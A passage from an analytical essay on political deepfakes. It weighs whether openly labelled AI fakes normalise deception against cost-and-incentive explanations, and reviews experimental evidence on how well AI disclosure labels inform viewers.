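If the law had banned all cloning of voices and faces, Wexton could not have spoken in a clone of her own voice, and the people in *Welcome to Chechnya* would have had to appear in shadow. Fraudsters, who break the law anyway, would have continued. The public would then have seen only dishonest uses of the technique, with no honest ones to compare them with.

This is a good argument against a total ban but not against narrower ones. For instance, a law could forbid realistic fakes of candidates who have not consented, without affecting Wexton. It would be useful even though some people would break it, because party committees have lawyers and would mostly obey it. Supporters of labelling may reply that legislation moves too slowly. Sarah Kreps says in The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) that lawmakers will be "addressing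 yesterday's problems". But this objection applies to disclosure laws as much as to bans.

### Whether familiarity teaches people to spot fakes

Open use might also protect people by showing them what AI can do. But people who learn how good fakes have become may start to doubt everything. Experiments give some support to both claims.

The evidence for the objection comes from Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*. They showed 1,396 Americans a video of an actor playing a politician who promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Some participants saw the genuine recording and others a deepfake version. Half of each group read a warning above the clip that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said. The warning made people more suspicious of both versions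 without making them better at judging which was fake. On a seven-point scale, it made them 0.5 points more inclined to call the deepfake fake and 0.73 points more inclined to call the genuine video fake.

In a second experiment, 1,925 people who knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican watched a genuine clip from 2002 in which he promised to protect the right to abortion. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2 to 34.6 percent. It also cut by 14.1 percentage points the share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion, so some people knew less about a real politician than they would have without the warning.

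But Ternovski and colleagues tested an alarming notice that gave no advice on how to tell real from fake. Teaching people how seems to work better. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons in an experiment with 1,200 Americans, who then judged ten AI-generated images and five real ones.

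| Lesson | Fakes recognized | Real images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% |
| Written tips on common errors | 68.8% | 83.0% |
| The same tips with example images | 74.3% | 80.0% |
| A game of finding the errors | 65.7% | 81.4% |
| Ten practice rounds with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% |
| An explanation of how AI makes images | 64.5% | 84.0% |

Only the tips, with or without examples, produced a statistically significant gain in spotting fakes. Geissler and colleagues conclude that none of the lessons made people more sceptical of real images, but that seems too confident. People who saw the example images scored 4 points lower than the untrained group at recognizing real ones, and the confidence interval includes a loss of up to 9 points. A gain of 13 points on fakes is still worth that loss, but the gain may not last, since no lesson had a significant effect two weeks later.

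The practice rounds are probably the closest test of the familiarity argument, because participants saw examples and learned which were AI-generated, but nobody pointed out the errors. The rounds did not improve detection. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) reports a similar result from 280 people. Those who first looked at example deepfakes were right 60.5 percent of the time, against 59.7 percent for those who did not. A labelled campaign ad or a speech in Wexton's cloned voice also gives people an example without teaching them how to spot a fake, so there is little reason to expect it to make them better at detection. Even training that points out errors will become outdated as image generators stop producing merged fingers and impossible shadows.

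Other work on prior warning, which psychologists call inoculation, is more encouraging. In *Psychological inoculation against deepfakes*, an experiment with 297 people, a video that showed and debunked deepfakes improved participants' ability to sort ten clips into real and fake by about 0.6 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. Zhang, Kim and Scott (2025), in *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation*, found that prior warning made political deepfakes less credible. Zhang, in *'Inoculation' helps people spot political deepfakes, study finds*, explains that a written warning and an interactive game both worked. However, participants in that study watched a deepfake of either Joe Biden or Donald Trump, with no genuine video for comparison, so lower credibility could reflect either better detection or the blanket suspicion that Ternovski and colleagues found. In *Unmasking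 Illusions* (2024), a warning did not improve people's ability to spot deepfakes but seemed to make them overconfident.

These experiments can show what causes people to detect or doubt fakes, but none measured whether people became less willing to make or excuse unlabelled fakes. Outside the laboratory, people may not rely on detection at all. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines how people reacted online to an AI-generated recording of Sudan's General al-Burhan supposedly ordering soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Most distrusted it, mainly because it clashed with their politics. Only 10.3 percent of comments mentioned the use of AI.

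By mid-2024, at least, familiarity with deepfakes had not produced general distrust in Britain. *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,403 adults and found that about half had seen deepfakes of celebrities and that over 90 percent worried that deepfakes would increase distrust in information. Yet most still trusted the audio and video they saw online. A single survey cannot show whether that trust was falling, and AI video has improved a great deal since.

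### The liar's dividend

Doubt about genuine material especially helps people who have done something wrong, because they can dismiss real evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for this benefit. Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios that he considers this a greater danger than people falling for fakes.

The main experimental test is *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), co-written by the same Daniel Schiff who objected to campaigns "normalising" deepfakes. Across five experiments, 15,287 Americans read about or watched a real scandal in which a former politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw a false claim from the politician that the story was misinformation. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed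 political opponents. The rest of the participants saw no response.

When the politician responded to written reports, stressing uncertainty raised support for them by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. When the politician responded to video, three of the four tests showed no significant benefit. The claims also had no significant effect on trust in the media.

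The dividend is therefore real, but these experiments found it mostly with written stories, which can be faked without AI. The remaining experiment found that claiming misinformation worked at least as well as a plain denial, but not clearly better. These results offer supporters of open labelling some reassurance, because they suggest that knowing about deepfakes had not yet made people disbelieve video.

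The exception came in November 2022, when blaming opponents helped politicians caught on video by 0.14 standard deviations, although it had not helped significantly in February 2021. Between the two experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 percent. Schiff and colleagues suggest greater familiarity as one possible reason, along with the recent midterm elections and differences between the two samples. They did not vary how many deepfakes people had seen, so the experiments could not show whether labelled deepfakes add to the liar's dividend. Labelled deepfakes could in principle do so, because they show as well as hidden ones that convincing fakes are possible.

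Signing genuine recordings would help some people, but not everyone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* acknowledges that signatures would stop people from passing off signed recordings as fake, but would make it easier to do this with unsigned ones. A villager's footage of soldiers, filmed on an old phone, might then be easier to dismiss than before. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) describes how a commander in a war crimes trial, shown a video of himself giving an unlawful order, might say that someone had cloned his voice. He could gain procedurally from the claim even if the judges rejected it. The people harmed would often be from the same at-risk communities that WITNESS wanted the framework to protect.

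### What the view predicts

If open labelling builds a better norm, unlabelled fakes should be rarer where labelled ones are common, or should attract heavier criticism when exposed. The amount of criticism is probably the better measure, because hidden fakes are hard to count. If labelled uses have set the standard, critics should also complain that the label is missing, even when the content is fairly mild and the person depicted consented.

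Disclosure laws make this hard to test, because a state that requires labels will have more labelled fakes and more complaints about missing labels even if campaigns learn nothing from each other. A fair test would compare how voters react to similar unlabelled fakes in places with the same law but different amounts of voluntary labelling. If open labelling builds a better norm, the candidate responsible should lose more support where voters are used to seeing labels, whereas the erosion view predicts a smaller loss there.

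## The view that cost and incentives drive misuse, whatever respected users do

Sceptics doubt that respected institutions have much influence on how other people use AI. They think people deceive when a fake is cheap to make, benefits them and carries little risk, and that fraudsters and unscrupulous campaigns do not need a party committee's example. If they are right, persuading respected institutions to give up labelled deepfakes would do little to reduce misuse.

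### One cause for both kinds of use

The argument starts with the tools. When a program for imitating voices or faces gets better or cheaper, honest and dishonest users usually benefit alike. Each potential user then weighs the gain from a fake against its price and the risk of exposure. Hiding the use of AI pays if

gain > price + (chance of exposure × loss from exposure).

Weak enforcement reduces the last part of the sum. For instance, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reports that US campaigns face no federal regulation of AI in politics. The table uses invented figures to apply the rule to two imaginary users.

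| | Anonymous group | Party committee |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a hidden fake | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance of exposure | 10% | 10% |
| Loss from exposure | $5,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected loss | $500 | $100,000 |
| A hidden fake pays if its price is below | $1,500 | No price is low enough |

If a better generator cuts the price of a convincing video from $5,000 to $500, the group gains a reason to make a hidden fake. The committee still has no reason to make a hidden one, but it may well publish a labelled fake, since nobody can expose what it has already disclosed. The fall in price leads to both fakes, even if neither maker has heard of the other.

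If cost and incentives drive misuse, the committee's fake would probably still appear first, as the erosion view also expects. Crude early tools can produce satire or an openly artificial ad but not a video that fools anyone, so open uses become worthwhile before deceptive ones. Large institutions can pay for new software sooner than small groups. Journalists also learn of a labelled fake the day it comes out but may take months to discover a hidden one. The order of events therefore fits both explanations equally well.

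The two views overlap. A campaign caught using a fake loses largely because voters, donors and reporters disapprove, and according to the erosion view, open fakes reduce this disapproval. If so, the committee's $1 million loss in the example would shrink as people got used to such videos. The cost-and-incentives view is a real rival only if it includes the further claim that open fakes barely change the expected loss, or that the people who misuse AI don't care much about disapproval.

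### Misuse that came before the respectable uses

The early history of deepfakes is better evidence for the view, because the misuse came first. According to Timothy Anderson of Stanford University, a forum opened on Reddit on 2 November 2017 for pornographic videos in which AI had put female celebrities' faces onto other people's bodies. The journalist Samantha Cole, who broke the story that December, recalls in VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created as a Way to Own Women's Bodies* that the videos were named after the Reddit user who posted the first ones. By mid-January 2018, members of these forums had built FakeApp, a program that made the technique easy to use, and production increased rapidly. MIT Technology Review (2020) recounts that a year later the practice had spread far beyond Reddit, with apps that could "strip" any woman in a photograph, in an article about the positive uses that emerged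 as the algorithms improved.

Fraud with cloned voices soon followed. In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm took a call from a man he believed to be his boss at the German parent company, who told him to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, described the case in The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) and believed that the caller had used commercially available software. According to Packet Storm's *Forget email*, the victim became suspicious only when a third call, asking for a second payment, came from an Austrian number. *Forget email* adds that the security company Symantec had seen three similar frauds by July 2019.

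By contrast, Eric Adams's calls, Jennifer Wexton's cloned voice and the Talarico ad all became public in 2023 or later. The answer to the first precedent question is therefore no for the first sexual deepfakes and the first voice frauds, and these political uses cannot have caused them.

Researchers may still have set an earlier precedent. NPR (2018), in its report on the pornographic videos, also described a video in which researchers openly demonstrated that they could change the facial expressions of Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin. A university's demonstration is a disclosed use by a respected institution, and it may have given others the idea, even though the chronology shows that politicians did not start the misuse.

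It also concerns only how misuse began. People on the Reddit forum clearly copied each other, and many more did so once FakeApp had made it easy. That fits the view that tools matter more than respectable examples, but Cole's article had publicized the technique only a month earlier, which could also explain some of the growth. Someone who makes pornography of a woman without her consent has already ignored a much stronger norm than any rule about labels. Supporters of the erosion view can concede all of these cases and say their argument was always about campaigns, advertisers and others with a reputation to protect.

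### What deception required in 2024

For political deception, the best-known support comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. In it, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the world's 2024 elections. They classed a case as deceptive if someone had used AI to make viewers believe outright false information, such as an invented statement by a candidate. They classed parody, chatbots' mistakes and openly translated speeches as non-deceptive.

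Of the 78 cases, 39 showed no deceptive intent. Nineteen of the 22 campaigning uses seemed meant to improve a campaign's material rather than mislead anyone. The other 39 cases were deceptive, but four of them were financial scams that used politicians' likenesses, which leaves 35 pieces of deceptive political communication.

Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI, for example by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor. None would have cost more than a few hundred dollars. The fake Biden call played a fixed recording, so an impersonator could have recorded it about as easily. One video in the database turned out to use a hired actor and no AI.

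This bears on the last question about precedent, whether people would have acted anyway, but it shows only that they could have. Someone who could have hired an impersonator might not have bothered, or might have chosen a voice clone because he had read about others who used one.

The finding also undermines the part of this view that concerns cost. If deceiving voters without AI costs only a few hundred dollars, AI saves a campaign almost nothing, and a further drop in price is unlikely to cause a surge in deception. Kapoor and Narayanan give incentives, especially demand, much more weight than the price of the tools. They argue that false stories succeed mainly among people who already agree with the message, and that AI has not made it any cheaper to get a story in front of an audience.

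Their estimates rely on a database that contains only known cases, and they acknowledge that it may have gaps. They also priced items one at a time. A few hundred dollars is trivial for one fake, but not when it is paid for each of several hundred versions in a dozen languages.

The second main source, *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a paper for the same institute, reviews research on AI in the 2023 and 2024 elections. Simon and Altay argue that politicians' existing willingness to misinform, lie and break other norms mattered far more than AI did. Researchers who collected 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India, for instance, found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen. The Indian media entrepreneur Ritu Kapur told an interviewer, "We didn't need AI for misinformation in the Indian elections", because politicians supplied plenty. Simon and Altay think AI gives new methods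 to people already inclined to stretch the truth.

Simon and Altay expect cheaper, more realistic fakes to help some people more than others. News organizations depend on their audience's trust and so use AI cautiously, while producers of misinformation have little to lose if they are caught. Simon and Altay also concede that propagandists may stop using crude edits once a convincing deepfake takes minutes to make instead of days.

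All this makes it plausible that a habitual liar learns nothing from a labelled deepfake. But Simon and Altay mainly ask whether AI affected elections, and fakes could have had little effect on voters while still influencing what other campaigns thought they could get away with. And if open fakes help make politicians more willing to lie, explaining misuse by that willingness is compatible with the erosion view.

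Both works describe 2024. Campaigns used AI far more in the 2026 midterms, spending over 3,000 times as much to promote AI-generated ads, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

### Why the ads did not come sooner

That growth is hard to explain by cheap tools alone, because cheap tools already existed in 2024. Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, reports that the New Orleans street magician who made the fake Biden recording said it took him 20 minutes and $1. Yet the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in that year's US campaigns, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. The project's researchers acknowledge in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that they catch obvious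 deepfakes and miss subtler uses of AI. But low cost alone could explain the timing only if they had missed almost all the spending on AI-generated ads in 2024.

Weaker laws don't explain it either. By the end of 2024, 16 states had passed laws on AI in elections, and by March 2026, 28 had laws on AI in political ads. Unless enforcement collapsed, campaigns faced more legal risk in 2026 than before.

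Price also doesn't explain why the parties use AI ads at different rates. Republican campaigns and groups made 81 percent of the AI ads that the Wesleyan researchers had found by 11 October 2026, although Democrats could buy the same software. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the project, told Rogelberg that campaigns adopt new technology slowly, partly because they worry about how their own voters will react, and that Republican voters are more willing to accept AI. Ridout's explanation relies on an incentive, but that incentive is the approval campaigns expect from their voters, which is an injunctive norm.

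Interviews outside the United States suggest something similar. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around those countries' 2024 elections. The interviewees in India included fact-checkers, journalists and people who made content, such as political consultants, influencers and advertisers. The content makers often kept the AI obvious to reduce the risk of legal trouble or damage to their reputation. They sometimes used a label, but more often a cartoonish or exaggerated look. Daepp and colleagues contrast this with explanations based on the cost, quality and distribution of deepfakes, citing earlier work by Kapoor and Narayanan and by Simon as examples.

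People who deceive in secret are unlikely to tell a researcher about it, so the interviews probably make the makers look more scrupulous than they are as a group. The interviews are still the most direct evidence here about motives, and they support only part of the cost-and-incentives view. Legal risk restrained people, as the view predicts, but so did concern for their reputation, and a precedent could weaken that concern by making fakes seem normal. The view is stronger for users whom local opinion can't reach. Daepp and colleagues found that existing social defences did little against people who used AI to produce large numbers of varied messages and to avoid detection.

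Supporters of the view can reply that the change was in video. In 2024 a cheap tool could produce a convincing voice or a striking still image, but a political ad needs a face, a voice and gestures that match for half a minute or more. If AI video became much cheaper and better in 2025, the timing of the 2026 surge fits the cost view. *AI Is Reshaping Political Ads* (Bonn, 2026) describes that year's AI ads as cheaper and harder for voters to spot. The reply also helps answer Kapoor and Narayanan's estimates, because an editor hired for a few hundred dollars would not have produced 85 seconds of a lifelike Talarico talking to the camera.

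The tools may also have been less available in 2024 than their low price suggests. OpenAI banned campaigns from using its services, and OpenAI and Meta said their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates, according to Tuquero. Many of those requests may have been jokes, but demand was evidently high well before the Talarico ad.

The reply seems right, but it leaves two facts unexplained. Both parties had access to better video, so it can't explain the gap between them. And cloned voices were already good and cheap in January 2024, yet nobody repeated the Biden call on that scale during the campaign. Enforcement may be the reason. Within months, the man who ordered the call faced 13 felony charges and the FCC's fine, and experts told Tuquero that laws and platforms' precautions had helped. But the public also loudly condemned the call. Because the punishment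 and the outcry came together, this case can't show which of them deterred others.

### Separating price from precedent

If cost and incentives drive misuse, it should rise when tools become cheaper or more realistic, fall when punishment becomes more likely, and otherwise stay much the same, whatever respected users have done. Suppose a developer releases a far better video generator in June, and a prominent party committee publishes its first labelled deepfake in October. On this view, unlabelled fakes should increase from June, and the committee's video should make no difference. If the erosion view is right, there should be a second increase after October, mainly among campaigns that saw the video.

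Such a clean gap will be rare, because committees tend to try new tools soon after they come out. The most useful cases are disclosed uses whose timing has nothing to do with the technology. Wexton's illness, for example, determined when she began using her cloned voice. If voice fraud had jumped in the following months with no new tool or change in enforcement to explain it, the jump would be hard to reconcile with the cost view. If fraud hadn't jumped, that would be weaker evidence for the view, since few people would take her speech as permission to commit fraud. A labelled attack ad would be a harder test, provided its date was determined by something other than a new generator, such as a candidate's late entry into a race.

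## Do labels keep an honest fake from working like a dishonest one?

Open labelling can build a better norm only if labels change how a fake affects its viewers. If a labelled deepfake left viewers with the same false beliefs about a candidate as the unlabelled version, the committee that added the label would have been more candid than a rival that left it off, but the candidate would be no better off. The distinction that supporters of labelling draw between honest and dishonest fakes would then mean little.

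A label makes a difference only if it stays attached to the content and viewers notice it, understand it and change their conclusions because of it. Most of the experiments test only the later steps, by putting a label where participants can hardly miss it and then asking what they believe.

### Labels that fall off

Social media companies mostly rely on users to label what they post. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn require users to disclose realistic synthetic content that could mislead people, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025). Some platforms also look for C2PA metadata, a signed record that a program can write into a file to show which AI tool made the content, who used the tool and how they edited the content. Viewers never see this record, so it informs them only if the platform reads it and displays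 a notice. The record is also easy to lose, because a screenshot creates a new file without it and platforms that do not support C2PA may remove it.

A notice inside the picture survives a screenshot, but people can edit it out. Someone who reposted 20 seconds from the middle of the Talarico ad would pass on only the smaller, fainter type, and someone who cropped the frame to fit a phone might remove even that. Developers can instead hide a watermark in the pixels, but as with metadata, viewers learn nothing unless a platform detects the mark and adds a notice. Software that tries to recognize unmarked AI images is still unreliable on images from generators it was not trained on.

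A disclosed use can therefore become an undisclosed one even though its maker never meant to hide anything. This complicates the precedent questions, because an unlabelled fake may be a cropped copy of a labelled one and not a new fake that it inspired. A law that binds only the maker also does nothing about the person who crops the clip. China has tried to close this gap. Its rules of September 2025 require both a visible notice and metadata, and penalize people who remove labels, according to Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*

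### Labels that nobody reads

Like the Talarico ad, an ad in Kentucky had a notice that was easy to miss. A political action committee used AI to show Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, holding hands with two Democratic congresswomen and checking into a hotel. In a video report for The Washington Times, Gerbo (2026) notes that the ad had a small disclaimer, "but the visuals do the work". Massie worried that older voters would not realize the images were AI-generated.

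Some people miss labels even in experiments. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed each participant a single post, sometimes with a small banner under the image. Some participants said afterwards that they had not noticed the banner at first. People scrolling through a busy feed would probably miss such banners more often.

Those who do see a label may not remember it. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a similar AI image, and labelled some of the AI images. Participants were poor at recalling where the picture came from, and the labels did little to correct their mistakes. Many thought the real photograph was AI-generated.

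Better label design can help viewers notice AI. TV Technology's *Study* describes an experiment with 900 Americans that tested four kinds of notice on video ads. All four made viewers more aware of the AI, and none made the ads less effective. That is good for advertisers, but it suggests that a label may not weaken a misleading ad.

Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, argues that most people will stop noticing labels once they are everywhere. This is a prediction, but Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that labels lose some of their effect with repeated exposure. If Irfan is right, supporters of open labelling face a trade-off, because each label will have less effect as more campaigns adopt the practice.

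### What people take a label to mean

Many people treat an "AI-generated" label on an image as if it showed whether the accompanying claim is true, but the label means only that someone used AI to make the image.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge whether social media posts were true. Both true and false posts came with either human-made or AI images. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on the AI images, and a third saw labels that were sometimes missing or on the wrong image.

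Participants seem to have taken the label as a sign that the claim was false. They correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9 percent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 percent when it did not. But people in the groups that saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. Labels made people slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false. Their average sensitivity score was 0.41, compared with 0.47 in the group without labels, where zero means guessing.

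The Talarico ad's label does not separate his real posts from the added remarks, so a viewer who takes "AI generated" to mean "false" would wrongly conclude that he never wrote the posts.

Results from other experiments differ on how far people confuse origin with truth. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which labels on AI images made participants less willing to believe and share political posts, even when the claims were true. In *It Works When It Works*, labels changed people's views about whether a human had made a political image, but not about whether it was truthful. The Debrief reports an experiment with just over 400 people in which AI labels made false science posts more credible and correct ones less credible. These studies used different posts and asked different questions, so their results may not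 conflict. Still, they give little reason to expect an AI label alone to lead people to judge a claim correctly.

### What people believe after a warning

Wittenberg and colleagues tested how much a label's wording matters. In two experiments in late 2023, 7,579 Americans each saw one post containing an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. The table shows how much some of the labels lowered belief in the post's main claim. The effects are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small.

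| Wording of the label | Experiment | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 1 | −0.14 |
| False | 1 | −0.23 |
| Manipulated | 1 | −0.27 |
| Altered, and could mislead people | 2 | −0.28 |
| AI-generated, and could mislead people | 2 | −0.34 |

Every label reduced belief, but the plain AI label reduced it less than most. It also had no significant effect on people's willingness to share the post in either experiment (−0.04 and −0.07). People share things for reasons other than accuracy, such as entertainment. A labelled fake might therefore spread about as far as an unlabelled one, and the label could be lost with each repost.

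Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made deepfakes to test whether people can disregard a video they know to be fake. In two experiments, participants watched a minute of apparently secret footage in which John Carter, a fictional local official, admitted taking a bribe. In a third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some participants first read a specific warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake, while others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. In the bribery experiments, a control group saw a version of the real footage in which background noise hid the confession. The table shows the share of people who thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

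| Experiment | People | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, general warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Confession hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, bribery | 175 | – | – | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| 2, bribery | 275 | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| 3, eating meat | 223 | 87.5% | – | 56.0% | – |

In the second experiment, the specific warning cut the share from 86.5 to 47.1 percent, against a baseline of 10.4 percent, so it removed about half of the video's influence. Some participants did not believe the warning. But even among those who were warned and thought the video was fake, about half in each experiment still relied on it to conclude that the person was guilty.

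John Carter existed only in the experiment, so participants may have treated his confession as part of a story, much as filmgoers accept that a character is guilty without thinking the film is real. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule out this explanation for their results. Their groups were also small, with 34 to 100 people in each.

They later joined a team that used much larger samples and an accusation instead of a confession. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. Some first saw a warning, for at least five seconds, that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was likely to be false. The warning made people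 less inclined to think the politician guilty, but they remained more suspicious of him than people who had only read about the crash. In the second experiment, some participants were also told that the witness had fraud convictions. The warning and this information together removed only about half of the deepfake's effect.

The story was still fictional, but it is harder to explain this result as people following the plot, because an accusation that nobody really made is no evidence against anyone. Spearing and colleagues suggest that the crash left participants wondering who was driving, and that they kept using the accusation because they had no other answer. Psychologists call this lingering effect of corrected misinformation the continued influence effect. An attack ad may leave fewer questions unanswered, because voters often know other things about the candidate. Spearing and colleagues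 think warnings might work better when a deepfake contradicts what a well-known person has said before. If so, labels would protect well-known politicians better than obscure ones.

Deepfakes may also damage politicians in ways that depend little on whether viewers believe them. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they targeted, and fact-checks did not fully restore it. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave viewers with negative feelings even if they recognize the ad as synthetic.

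Labels may have worked partly because the videos had flaws. When Clark and Lewandowsky asked warned participants why they thought a deepfake was fake, 62 to 80 percent mentioned something about the video itself, such as visual defects, while only 20 to 43 percent mentioned the warning. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) also found in *Is Seeing Believing?* that flaws make a deepfake less credible. As generators improve and the flaws disappear, people will have to rely more on the label, and it is uncertain how many will believe it.

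### Persuasion is not the same as deception

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested AI labels on written arguments. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), even though 94.6 percent of people who saw the AI label believed it.

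This is strong evidence that people can notice, understand and believe a label and still find the message just as persuasive. But it is weak evidence about whether labelled deepfakes deceive people. A good argument for paying student athletes is just as good if AI wrote it, so readers had no obvious reason to discount it. Calling the model an "expert" may also have added to its authority. A video of a politician confessing is different because it is evidence only if the politician really confessed. Viewers who learn that it is fake should disregard it, but the experiments with deepfakes suggest that many do not.

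Jennifer Wexton had every right to persuade the House in a voice she had disclosed as AI-generated, so a label on her speech only had to identify the voice as artificial. A label on an attack ad must also stop viewers from believing that an opponent said things he never said.

### How many viewers a label reaches

The losses at each step multiply. The share of viewers a label informs is

share informed = share of views in which the label survives × share of those viewers who notice it.

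Suppose, with invented figures, that a labelled deepfake gets a million views, 600,000 of the original and 400,000 of reposts. If half the repost views are of copies that have lost the label, the label appears in 800,000 views, or 80 percent. If half of those viewers notice it, it informs 40 percent of the audience. The other 600,000 views are in effect views of an unlabelled fake, although the campaign did disclose the AI. A larger label that 90 percent of those viewers noticed would raise the share informed to 72 percent, but no label could raise it above 80 percent without surviving more reposts.

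Being informed is still not enough. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first and third experiments, 39 of the 125 people who received a specific warning about a deepfake (31 percent) both believed it was fake and did not use it to conclude that the person was guilty. If the same proportion applied to the informed 40 percent, the label would fully work for about 12 percent of the audience.

That estimate may be too low for a well-known politician, whom viewers can judge on other evidence, and it leaves out viewers whom the label only made less certain. It may be too high for a label in the corner of a screen, because Clark and Lewandowsky's participants read their warning before the video began. Even so, the calculation shows how a label can have a real effect in the laboratory and still leave most of a campaign's audience with the same impression as an unlabelled fake would.

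### What labels do for the fakes without them

Labels can also affect content that does not carry them. In two experiments with 6,739 participants in all, *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that putting warnings on some fake news headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Readers apparently assumed that fact-checkers had approved anything without a tag. In the first experiment, the warnings lowered a headline's perceived accuracy by about 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised that of headlines without warnings by about 0.011. MIT News reports that adding "Verified" tags to true stories eliminated the problem. Explaining the rules to readers may not be enough, since *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists when researchers tell participants how they chose what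 to label.

AI labels could work the same way, as the earlier example of 1,000 videos suggested. Labelled fakes would then help unlabelled ones without changing anyone's norms, even if the people making the unlabelled fakes had never heard of the labelled ones.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested AI labels on 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each user saw 12 posts, half with authentic photographs and half with AI images. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images had labels. An "AI-generated" label lowered people's confidence that the event had happened by 0.27 standard deviations. In the groups that saw labels, confidence in the images without them rose by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the size of that drop.

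However, the gain was statistically significant only for the authentic photographs, at 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. For unlabelled AI images it was 0.011, which could be chance. If labels mainly make people more confident in genuine photographs, they do some good. Pawelczyk and colleagues caution that their study was too small to establish which kind of image benefits. Taking their estimates at face value, unlabelled fakes would have to outnumber labelled ones by about eight to one before their gain in credibility outweighed the labelled fakes' loss of 0.091 each. But the hidden fakes are probably more harmful, so this comparison may understate the problem.

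*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that labelling only some content made the rest seem more authentic, but *It Works When It Works* found that labels had almost no overall effect on how people judged unlabelled AI images. The labels led people to assume that unlabelled images were authentic but also made them more suspicious in general, and these two effects apparently cancelled out. The balance could easily shift with how many labels people see and how much they trust whoever applies them.

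In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, the groups that saw labels found false claims with human-made images more credible. Someone can make such a post without AI by putting a false caption on a real photograph. Even perfect labelling of AI content could therefore help people who deceive by older methods.

### A test that would settle it

These experiments mostly assigned labels at random, so they can show how labels change what viewers believe, but not whether other campaigns imitate labelled fakes. They also tested the steps separately, often with fictional people or single images, so it is unclear how well labels work on real political deepfakes in circulation.

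A better test would show people one of three versions of an ad like the Talarico one in their own social media feeds: the candidate's old posts as plain text, the deepfake without a label, or the deepfake with the campaign's label. A week later, researchers would ask participants whether the candidate had made the remarks added in the deepfake and what they thought of him, then explain the deception. The label would separate honest use from deception if the labelled group made about as few mistakes as the group that read the text, but would do little to prevent deception if they made about as many as the group that saw no label.

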